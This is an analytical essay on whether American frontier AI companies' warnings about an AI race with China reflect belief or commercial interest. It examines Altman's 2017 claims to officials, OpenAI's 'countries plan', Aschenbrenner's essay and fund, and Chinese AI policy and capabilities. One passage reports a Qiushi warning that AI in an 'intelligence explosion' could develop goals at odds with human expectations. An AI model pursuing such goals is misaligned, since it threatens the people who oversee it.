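# Conviction and commercial interest in what frontier AI companies say about China

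## What the companies say about China, and how belief can be told from interest

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and the best known are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their leaders often describe the work as a contest with China. Put simply, they claim that the two countries are racing to build the most powerful AI and that America must win. Executives and investors have made this race claim in newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, long essays and letters to the White House. Critics answer that the people making it stand to profit if Washington accepts it. The claim can be true and also profitable to the people making it, so their sincerity is hard to judge. Whether they are sincere is also a separate question from whether China is in fact racing.

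American worry about losing to China in AI goes back to 2017, when China's State Council (its cabinet) set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea from there through the defence industry and two presidencies. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most valuable work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that recommendation alongside President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Scholars call the underlying view techno-nationalism. It holds that a country's security and standing depend on leading in a technology, so the success of its firms becomes a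 national interest.

The firms earn their money in different ways. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and earns its revenue from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use its models. Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei and founded by researchers who left OpenAI alarmed at its pace, sells its Claude models mainly to businesses and programmers. Google DeepMind, co-founded by Demis Hassabis, is part of Google, which earns its money mainly from advertising and cloud computing. Meta, run by Mark Zuckerberg, also relies on advertising, and Elon Musk's xAI sells access to its Grok chatbot. Other companies have a large stake in the debate but do not train leading general models. Nvidia designs most of the specialised AI chips, Palantir and Scale AI sell software and data services to armed forces, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups.

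Labs without an advertising business behind them need outside capital on a scale few companies ever have. *季虧65%仍喊多 AI股神信件點名輸家* (黃, 2026) summarises Anthropic's prospectus, which put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $17 billion and commitments for computing power and infrastructure at about $900 billion. The commitments equal some thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate. The company raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest such offering on record. A company in that position benefits greatly if investors and governments believe this spending is a national necessity.

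### Two versions of the race claim

Speakers who say that America must beat China can mean two rather different things.

One version of the argument is that AGI is near and will lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that whoever has superintelligence first will gain a lead nobody can reverse. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI before the United States does. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described an "entente" of democracies that would scale up quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. The natural policy is export controls (the American rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and some other countries), along with tight security at the labs.

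The other version of winning is about market share. David Sacks, as Trump's White House adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." This version has no finish line, and several officials who held it doubted that AGI was close. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares it to a race for oil, and the first version to a race for nuclear weapons. The natural policy under this view is to sell American technology as widely as possible. Phenomenal World (2025) explains the shift commercially, arguing that American technology firms had reached the limits of what they could earn under hardware controls and began to look abroad.

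The two versions conflict over chip exports. On the first, every advanced chip that reaches China shortens the American lead. On the second, Chinese developers who build on American chips stay dependent on American suppliers, and a ban only pushes them to make their own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models and sells no chips, wants the controls tightened. A company can therefore talk about "beating China" without committing to any particular policy, and can usually find a version that suits its business.

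### Conviction, commercial interest and motivated belief

The most charitable explanation is conviction: the speaker believes the race claim and would act on it even against their own interest. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, found "a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game" in the early writings of Amodei and Altman. She distinguished the heads of the labs from the firms that sell to the military or invest in those that do, which she thought probably cared mainly about profit.

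Critics prefer to explain what the companies say about China by commercial interest. If others accept the race claim, a company can raise capital more easily, win government contracts, face lighter rules, or see its competitors weakened. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in Washington to the magazine Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Of these gains, contracts are the easiest to count. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one, and in January 2025 he took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive Alex Karp makes similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion, by Transformer's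 count.

People who believe in a law and people who profit from it can both support it. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), after two groups that supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists publicly supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they closed the legal competition for a day. A politician could take the bootleggers' money and cite the Baptists' reasons. Yandle's account explains well why a China argument succeeds in Washington, where security hawks supply the reasons and companies supply the lobbyists. It is less useful for understanding an individual chief executive, because the head of a frontier lab may have both motives. The companies' critics have ties of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that once gave OpenAI $30 million and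 has close links with Anthropic.

That leaves motivated belief, which a person holds sincerely but has formed or kept partly because it is profitable or flattering. The psychologist Ziva Kunda explained how this works in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People try to build a case for what they want to believe that would convince a neutral observer, but they search memory and evidence selectively and stop when the case looks good enough. Their wishes can therefore sway their beliefs much more when the evidence is ambiguous than when it is clear, and evidence about the long-run intentions of a secretive foreign government is highly ambiguous.

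The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others. Someone who believes his own story doesn't seem nervous, keeps his account straight and has nothing to hide. William von Hippel and Trivers gave the fullest statement of this idea in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). It is hard to test as an account of human evolution, but the argument about AI companies needs only a weaker version, in which nobody deceives himself. Investors and officials fund founders who persuade them, and sincere people are more persuasive than people who are pretending, so the founders who get funded will tend to be those who sincerely hold beliefs that attract funding.

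In *Myths of Empire* (1991), a study of why great powers over-expand, the political scientist Jack Snyder described the same drift in whole countries. Groups that gain from expansion, such as navies, heavy industry and colonial lobbies, are small and well organised, while the taxpayers and soldiers who bear the burden are many and scattered. These groups exaggerate foreign threats to win support, and they trade favours with one another, so the final policy can be more aggressive than any one of them wanted. Snyder also noticed that later leaders, who grew up on the propaganda, take it for fact, so what began as self-interest can become conviction within a generation. Something like this may have happened faster in AI, where, according to Transformer, many influential people in Silicon Valley and Washington now treat the race as a fact.

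A motivated belief can still be true. A surgeon who earns more by operating may be right that the patient needs the operation.

### Five tests and their weaknesses

The most obvious test is timing. If a leader warned about China before the company stood to gain from the warning, commercial interest cannot easily explain it. Zuckerberg does badly on this test. In 2016, while Facebook was courting the Chinese government, he went jogging through Tiananmen Square. Two years later, facing senators after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, he said that if Washington restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." He made this claim when Facebook faced the threat of regulation, and he has kept to it. In August 2026, as Rendall and colleagues record, he was calling for "actions that accelerate American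 innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." But China had published its plan between 2016 and his testimony, so he may have changed his mind because the facts had changed. Early warnings can also be self-interested, because a founder who expects to need billions has a commercial interest years before the company has any revenue. An early warning like the one Altman gave US officials in 2017 is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than it seems.

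Comparing a person's private and public statements gets closer to what they think. An executive who tells Congress that China is months from victory but tells friends that it is years behind has shown that he doesn't believe his testimony. But outsiders learn of private remarks through leaks, lawsuits and the memories of people who have since fallen out with the speaker, and none of these is a fair sample. A private remark may also be a sales pitch if a customer or investor is present. Nor can the comparison identify someone who has come to believe what is in his financial interest, because he will say the same thing in public and in private.

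Costly signals avoid the problem of access, because anyone can see what a company gives up. Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see ability directly, but if able people find a degree easier to earn, having one marks them out, even if they learned nothing useful. If the degree were equally hard for everyone, employers could learn nothing about ability from it, however hard it was. James Fearon applied the idea to international politics, where governments have strong reasons to overstate their resolve. His *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make itself believed. It can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which it bears immediately and whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands with a public commitment that will do it serious harm only if it backs down. A lab sinks costs when it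 cuts off paying customers in China, and a chief executive ties his hands when he declares that the company will never take money from dictators.

The weakness is that outsiders can't easily measure how much a company is sacrificing. A sacrifice may be offset by a better reputation, by recruits who want to work for a principled company, or by damage to a competitor. Some positions also look like sacrifices but aren't. For example, a lab that sells no chips loses no sales when it asks the government to ban chip exports.

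One test of conviction is whether a speaker applies the same standard to other autocracies as to China. The reason speakers give most often is that dictators must not control powerful AI, which should rule out the Gulf monarchies as well as Beijing. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner accepted this in 2024, when he wrote that America must build its computing clusters at home and not "in dictatorships that offer easy money." A company that warns about Chinese autocracy while building data centres for another autocrat needs to explain the difference. It might argue that only China has the people and industry to overtake the United States, and that a Gulf state that does not buy from Americans will buy from Chinese firms. Such a deal is also fully consistent with the market-share version of the race claim. The test is therefore useful for judging speakers who argue from democracy,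 but hardly at all for those who argue from American dominance.

If commercial interest drives talk of beating China, companies with more to gain from such talk should do more of it. Wright (2025), in *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, tested this half in jest. He gave ChatGPT the submissions that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had sent in response to the Trump administration's request for comments on AI policy. He asked it to rank the companies by how much they stressed beating China, and again by how much they asked for subsidies or loose regulation. OpenAI came first in both rankings, as Wright's cynical hypothesis predicts, but this is weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of three companies would put the same company first a third of the time. A sincere believer in the race would also ask for more help, because he thinks more depends on it. Wright himself judges Amodei's hawkishness "more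 genuinely ideological, and less opportunistic" than Altman's.

When a founder's beliefs match the company's commercial interests, the beliefs may have come first, because people choose their businesses partly based on what they believe. A company's statements are also uncertain evidence of its founder's beliefs. Policy staff and lawyers draft submissions to the White House, and the founder may have written none of the text.

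### What a costly refusal is worth

A little arithmetic shows how much these tests can deliver. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose an observer is undecided about a chief executive, and puts the odds that he is a believer rather than an opportunist at 1 to 1. New evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a believer would do this ÷ chance that an opportunist would do this)

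The executive now gives a speech about the danger of losing to China. A believer would give it with probability 0.9, and so would an opportunist, because it requires no sacrifice and is good for business. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds that the executive is a believer stay at 1 to 1, even after ten more such speeches.

Next he turns down a lucrative contract because, he says, it would help an autocracy to build powerful AI. Suppose a believer would refuse with probability 0.6 and an opportunist with probability 0.1. The ratio is 6, so an undecided observer's odds that he is a believer rise from even to 6 to 1, or about 86%. A more suspicious observer goes from 1 to 4 (20%) to 6 to 4 (60%). Both have moved a long way, but they still disagree. Had he accepted the contract, the ratio would have been 0.4 to 0.9, and the undecided observer would have dropped to about 31%. Accepting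 counts against conviction less strongly than refusing counts in favour, because on these numbers even believers accept four times in ten.

The ratio of 6 depends on the assumption that an opportunist would refuse with a probability of only 0.1. If a refusal brings admiring press coverage and helps with hiring, that probability might be 0.4, and the ratio falls to 1.5. This illustrates Spence's condition that the act has to be much harder for one type of person than for the other. For the same reason, a second refusal rarely multiplies the odds by six again. Once a company is known for its principles, an opportunist at its head has a reputation to protect, so refusing becomes easier for him.

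We can now add the motivated believer and give the three explanations equal chances at the start. Whatever led him to believe the race claim, he thinks it is true when the contract arrives, so he also refuses with probability 0.6. After the refusal, conviction and motivated belief each have a probability of 46%, and opportunism has 8%. The refusal makes opportunism much less likely but does not help separate the other two. A motivated believer might be a little quicker to find reasons why this particular contract is different. If his chance of refusing is 0.5, each refusal favours conviction over motivated belief by a factor of 1.2. It would then take ten independent refusals to reach the factor of six by which a single refusal favours conviction over opportunism.

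Conviction can be distinguished from motivated belief when a company's commercial interest changes but the evidence about China does not. A leader who keeps the old view of China after it starts to lose the company money is more likely to hold it from conviction than one whose view changes with the business. Clear cases are scarce because a company's business and the news from China tend to change in the same years.

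### Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He left in 2024 and that June published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that became one of the most widely read statements of the race claim.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, argued that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 of its own soldiers. He argued that China was behind but could catch up, because it builds power plants far faster than the United States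 and could steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American labs. He also considered a narrow lead dangerous, because America would have to rush if it were only two months ahead. With a two-year lead, it could spend, say, six months making the systems safe. He thought an early treaty with China would be too easy to break, and proposed offering Beijing a deal once it was clear that America would win.

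He also called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing clusters and power, and was soon investing in it. Aschenbrenner introduces himself on the essay's website, in *About*, as the founder of "an investment firm focused on AGI", with money from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The firm is named after the essay, which Fortune (2026) called its "launching pad". When an investor quoted in Fortune's *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (2025) asked why he chose a hedge fund over a venture capital firm, Aschenbrenner replied that AGI would affect the economy so much that only the most liquid markets allowed one to profit from it fully.

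According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, the fund began with about $225 million and invested in companies that supplied the AI boom: data-centre operators such as CoreWeave, memory-chip makers, power companies, and crypto miners that had converted to AI. Its assets passed $20 billion. It had reportedly borrowed at about four to one, and when AI shares fell in July 2026, it lost roughly two-thirds of its value in a month. To repay its lenders, it had to sell most of its listed shares at a discount to the investment firm Citadel. By November it again managed more than $10 billion, including an Anthropic stake that Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* puts at an estimated $5 billion. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, reports that the fund was still up 88.5% for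 the year to September and that it forecast superintelligence for 2028 in a letter to investors dated 24 November.

Aschenbrenner published the essay before his fund made its profits, which suggests conviction. But the essay also made him famous, and he used that fame to raise money, as an opportunist would have planned. His losses are stronger evidence of conviction. Someone who was only selling a story about AGI could have collected his fees and invested cautiously. Aschenbrenner borrowed heavily to bet on his own forecast and, on paper, lost a fortune of his own. Fund managers gamble largely with other people's money, so the losses are weaker evidence than their size suggests, but his positions make it hard to believe that he doubted what he wrote about AI.

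His portfolio is good evidence that he expected AGI soon, but almost no evidence that he believed what he wrote about a race with China. Shares in data centres and memory chips go up when Americans build more of them, whether out of fear of Beijing or because customers want chatbots, so he could hold all those shares without believing in the race. He does gain if others believe in it, since a government that fears China will help to get the clusters built and will be more reluctant to hamper Anthropic.

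## How well the claim of a Chinese race fits the evidence

Whether China is racing matters to the companies' sincerity, because someone who keeps repeating a claim against the available evidence invites suspicion. But an error counts against a speaker's sincerity only if he could have known better. In the late 1950s many American officials thought the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed only a handful of launchers. Nor does a claim's truth prove that the speaker is sincere, since he may repeat it because it is useful, without having checked it. The heads of frontier labs know a good deal about Chinese models, which their staff can download and test, but much less about what China's leaders intend.

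People who describe a race usually combine three claims: that China is close behind the United States, that its government is racing to build AGI, and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Any of these can be true without the others. Chinese companies could be close behind while the government cares mainly about manufacturing, and a Chinese lead could be dangerous even if the government hadn't planned it.

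### What Beijing plans and pays for

China's most comprehensive statement of AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It resembles Internet+, a 2015 programme to spread the internet through existing industries. Transformer describes the AI+ Initiative's most urgent aims as boosting the economy and coping with demographic problems. The government went slightly further in the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, which said it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." Even that wording is ambiguous, because the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests wide use more than human-level ability.

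China's president used similar language at a conference in Shanghai in July. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called AI "a new engine of world economic growth", and the four principles he proposed to other governments included neither AGI nor superintelligence. In June, a contributor to *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (红旗文稿, 2026), a collection of essays in a Communist Party journal, described AI as a new kind of "production tool". He admitted that China still depended on others for high-end training chips, but hoped the shortage would make China give up the Western "brute-force aesthetics" of piling up computing power.

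A government is unlikely to reveal a secret AGI programme in a five-year plan, so money and chips are better evidence. Training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips working together. If Beijing wanted AGI quickly and had few such chips, it would probably take them from competing companies and give them to one project. Transformer found no concerted move of that kind. The sums are also far smaller in China than in the United States. Zhipu, one of China's leading labs, had raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan, a technology specialist at Brookings, cited estimates in the think tank's podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that American spending on data centres and computing would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027.

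Some evidence supports the claim that China is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment, and a report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. But a government might do both simply because it thought AI was very important, without seeing itself as in a race.

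It would also be unfair to demand a state project as proof of racing, because the United States would fail that test. Washington has not centralised its computing power either, and Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its own export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The American contestants are companies, so a fair comparison has to include Chinese companies as well.

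### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the race is a fiction

The best-known case against the race claim comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of frontier AI. In his book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), he concludes that the story of China racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also argues that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. If Americans speed up out of fear of China, China's leaders may decide they have to as well.

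He and the researcher Kristy Loke described much of his evidence in The Wire China in September 2025. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target. The most telling evidence is the government's response after Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched Western ones. That would have been a natural moment to start a crash programme, but the government instead redoubled its efforts to get businesses to adopt AI.

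The sources for this argument are less independent than they look, because Transformer's article is largely based on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. But specialists outside this group broadly agree. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who says Xi sees AI as useful to a huge number of industries, whereas Americans ask whether each new result means AGI is close. Chan calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning it takes AI very seriously without organising its policy around AGI.

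R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, partly disagrees. On the Brookings podcast he accepted that "race" was too simple a word and said in America it served partly to justify policies after the fact. But he thought a race was "more baked into the dynamic in China", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans invented the race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and those who say China is racing may have different races in mind. His argument is about superintelligence and has little bearing on the claim that China and the United States are competing for customers. That claim is right. China has openly aimed to lead the world in AI since 2017, and its companies offer developers everywhere cheap alternatives to American models.

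### Chinese founders and official language in 2026

Thompson found that by September 2026 experts were less certain that China was not seeking AGI. A leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building it. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, both name AGI as their goal. Other Chinese labs talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

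These statements deserve the same scepticism as American ones. Liang was speaking in private, but to investors. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe. But he also says they see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and build on their work, which would mean they are in the race but aren't trying to come first.

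Chinese researchers may also mean something different by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to it, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao argue that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes that this definition suits a country with strong robotics and few advanced chips, just as the idea of a sudden explosion of software suits a country with plenty of chips. Motivated reasoning on both sides would produce this pattern.

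Official language changed too, mainly by treating superintelligence as a danger. In January the *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), in which one of its commentators discussed superintelligence with the safety researcher Zeng Yi. The next month China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried English excerpts from an interview between the two on why safety should come first. In September, after a week of American warnings that AI might destroy humanity, Beijing rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Yet The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. When Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" later that month, China's foreign ministry said that it "respects"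 the change and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

The largest change came in mid-November, when a writer in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The warning appeared again on the journal's website, 求是网, on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called the November article the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article does not call for a slowdown and may express only the journal's own view.

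If China's leaders share that view, they have accepted a main premise of the American argument for racing. They could conclude from it that both countries should hold back or that China cannot let America get there first, and they have published nothing that commits them to the second conclusion.

### How far behind China is

The claim that China is close behind has better support. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. According to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth among 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. K3 also came first in a test of writing code for web pages. DeepSeek released the final version of its V4 Pro in August, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one cybersecurity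 test. All three Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines.

周 concludes that the gap keeps narrowing. But a ranking from the summer goes out of date quickly, and American labs have released stronger models since. Such rankings also cover only the models that outsiders can use, so they understate the American lead if American labs keep their best systems to themselves for some months.

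Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months by finding how long ago the best American model first reached the best Chinese model's current test score. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, used this method in January 2026 and found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast in June that the gap was three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asked. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the lead in research and development at a few months in late October.

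The gap in computing power is much wider. Parrack, who uses the figures to argue that America has room to slow down, estimates the overall American advantage at about 9 to 1, and that of one leading American lab over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. Research speeds up by less than the increase in chips, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that 3.5 times the computing power gives about 1.9 times the research speed, roughly the square root of 3.5. If the same rule held for whole countries, and each put all its chips into a single project, the American project would work about three times as fast as the Chinese one. If only China pooled its chips, any single American lab would lose much of its advantage, so a Chinese decision to centralise computing power would be an important warning.

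China can be only months behind with so much less computing power partly because following takes less of it than leading. A follower already knows which methods work, and can train its models on the outputs of better ones. It might struggle to overtake the leader, because it would then have to find the next method itself. Chan also believes export controls are making it harder for Chinese labs to keep pace. A small gap in test scores is therefore good evidence that Chinese labs are close behind, but weak evidence that they are about to take the lead.

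A company can quote the figure in months to make Washington feel urgency, and an official can quote the figure for chips to sound confident. The Brookings episode opens with clips of two members of Trump's cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese were "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." Both can be sincere, since someone who believes America is ahead may still fear that it will lose.

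### Whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous

Whether a Chinese lead would be dangerous depends on what very capable AI could do and how China's government would use it, so test scores and five-year plans are little help in judging the claim. Sheehan told Thompson that Bessent has said a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan countered that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Nobody can test either view, because superintelligence does not yet exist.

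Military use of today's models is less speculative. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the Chinese state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's models and could drive itself in support of combat. Better models could give China a military advantage even if they fall well short of superintelligence. But a model can be useful to an army without matching people at everything, so this is not evidence of a race to AGI.

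A lab leader can sincerely fear a Chinese lead while knowing that Beijing is not racing at present. Amodei's warning about China surpassing the United States concerns what would happen if China built powerful AI first, so he needs to believe only that this is possible. But someone who holds this view ought to worry about provoking the race he fears. Transformer reports that at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the Trump administration's new AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Someone who only wants the contracts and lighter rules that come with a race does not have this reason to avoid starting one.

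The evidence is strongest against the claim that Beijing already has a dedicated AGI programme. Because that is a claim about present fact rather than a fear about the future, anyone who makes it should be able to say how they know.

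## Sam Altman's 2017 warning to US officials, and how his account of China changed

In the summer of 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" in China. To keep pace with it, he said, OpenAI would need public funding in the billions. When they pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several later meetings. After one of them, he told an official that he would follow up with evidence, but he never did.

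Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in an April 2026 New Yorker profile, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit with about 55 staff. Altman had helped to found it but was still running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups. OpenAI had nothing to sell, so he had no revenue to protect, but it would soon need far more money than its donors had given.

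### How good the evidence for the meetings is

For the whole profile, Farrow and Marantz talked to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and to Altman himself more than a dozen times, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, an interview with both reporters. But only a handful of people can have been in the room with the intelligence officials, and the finding that China had no such project may depend on even fewer. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, attributes the finding to intelligence officials in general, while Transformer attributes it to a single official, who concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch."

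Altman's 2017 claim about a secret Chinese crash programme was almost certainly false. No sign of one has come to light in the nine years since, and what is known of Beijing's spending and plans suggests there wasn't one. An official's failure to find such a project doesn't prove that it didn't exist, and American monitoring of Chinese AI was probably patchy. *China's Advanced AI Research*, a later report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a prototype system for tracking it, which suggests that analysts still lacked a good one.

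Altman told The New Yorker that he "does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. He disputed the wording but not the meetings or the request for money. The wording also sounds like him. In May 2015, two years before the meetings, he used the phrase for something he wanted to build himself, asking Elon Musk whether Y Combinator should "start a Manhattan Project for AI", according to *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence on the forum LessWrong.

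Some of the profile's other material comes from people with a stake in Altman's reputation. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the profile draws on memos about how Altman treated colleagues, written by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who both left to found their own AI companies. The account of the 2017 meetings has a better source, an intelligence official with no competing lab to promote.

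### The plan to make governments compete for OpenAI

The New Yorker also reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed raising money from several governments at once, including China's. Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser, had given a presentation on how to avoid a global arms race. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, co-founder Greg Brockman then proposed that OpenAI instead exploit the rivalry between the great powers, Russia and China among them, perhaps by getting them to bid against each other. Staff came to know this as the "countries plan".

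Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that Brockman wanted a prisoner's dilemma in which "all of the nations need to give us funding". Each government would have reason to fund OpenAI whatever its rivals did, either to avoid falling behind those that paid or to get ahead of those that didn't. So every government would pay, even if they would all have preferred that none did. Altman's warning put the same kind of pressure on the US government alone, since officials who believed that China was already paying for AGI would feel that they had to pay as well.

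Executives raised the plan with at least one potential donor, then dropped it the same month after several employees talked about quitting. OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says people only discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between nations. Brockman says he wasn't serious. Marantz told WNYC Studios about another defence, that OpenAI had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it. That defence is hard to reconcile with the others, because it implies the plan was real and denies only that OpenAI would have charged for the technology. Clark now works for Anthropic, so his memory deserves some caution, but the reporters also had documents from the time.

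Someone who saw a Chinese state project as a grave threat to America should have immediately rejected any plan to offer China the technology. Hedley had the impression that Altman worried more about losing staff than about causing a war between great powers, though this is only one former colleague's impression, and the plan was reportedly Brockman's. There is also a respectable case for sharing AGI with every major country so that none can dominate the others, but it is hard to hold that view while telling Washington that it must pay OpenAI to keep up with Beijing.

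### What the founders wrote to each other about China

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its change from a non-profit to a commercial company, and the case made many of the founders' early emails public. OpenAI (2024) published more of them in its own defence. China comes up in just one thread of the emails as released, though the parties blacked out some passages.

China's State Council published its AI plan on 20 July 2017. Early the next morning, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about it. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this was perhaps "another reason to change course." Brockman agreed completely and set out three stages for OpenAI. It would remain a research non-profit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company working on AI and hardware in 2018, and later turn into a "Government project (when: ??)".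 Altman is not among the named recipients.

The thread supports Altman in one respect, because it shows that his co-founders took China seriously in private that same summer and expected to work with the government eventually, so his request for public money followed a plan they shared. But Musk feared theft, which assumes that OpenAI had something China lacked, whereas Altman was telling officials that OpenAI needed billions to keep pace. Nobody in the thread mentions a Chinese AGI project, which would have been much bigger news than the article. If Altman had heard about one and believed it, he had strong reason to tell his co-founders, though he could have done so by phone.

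Musk called China "another" reason because the founders already had one. On 12 July Sutskever had told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI's spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, and that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. The next day, Brockman and Musk discussed whether a non-profit was still the right structure. In September Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations, and said $100 million was possible if one large donor came through. Even $100 million would have covered only 1% of a $10 billion hardware bill. So Altman was probably sincere when he told officials that OpenAI needed billions, and the founders had recognised that need before China first appears in their emails.

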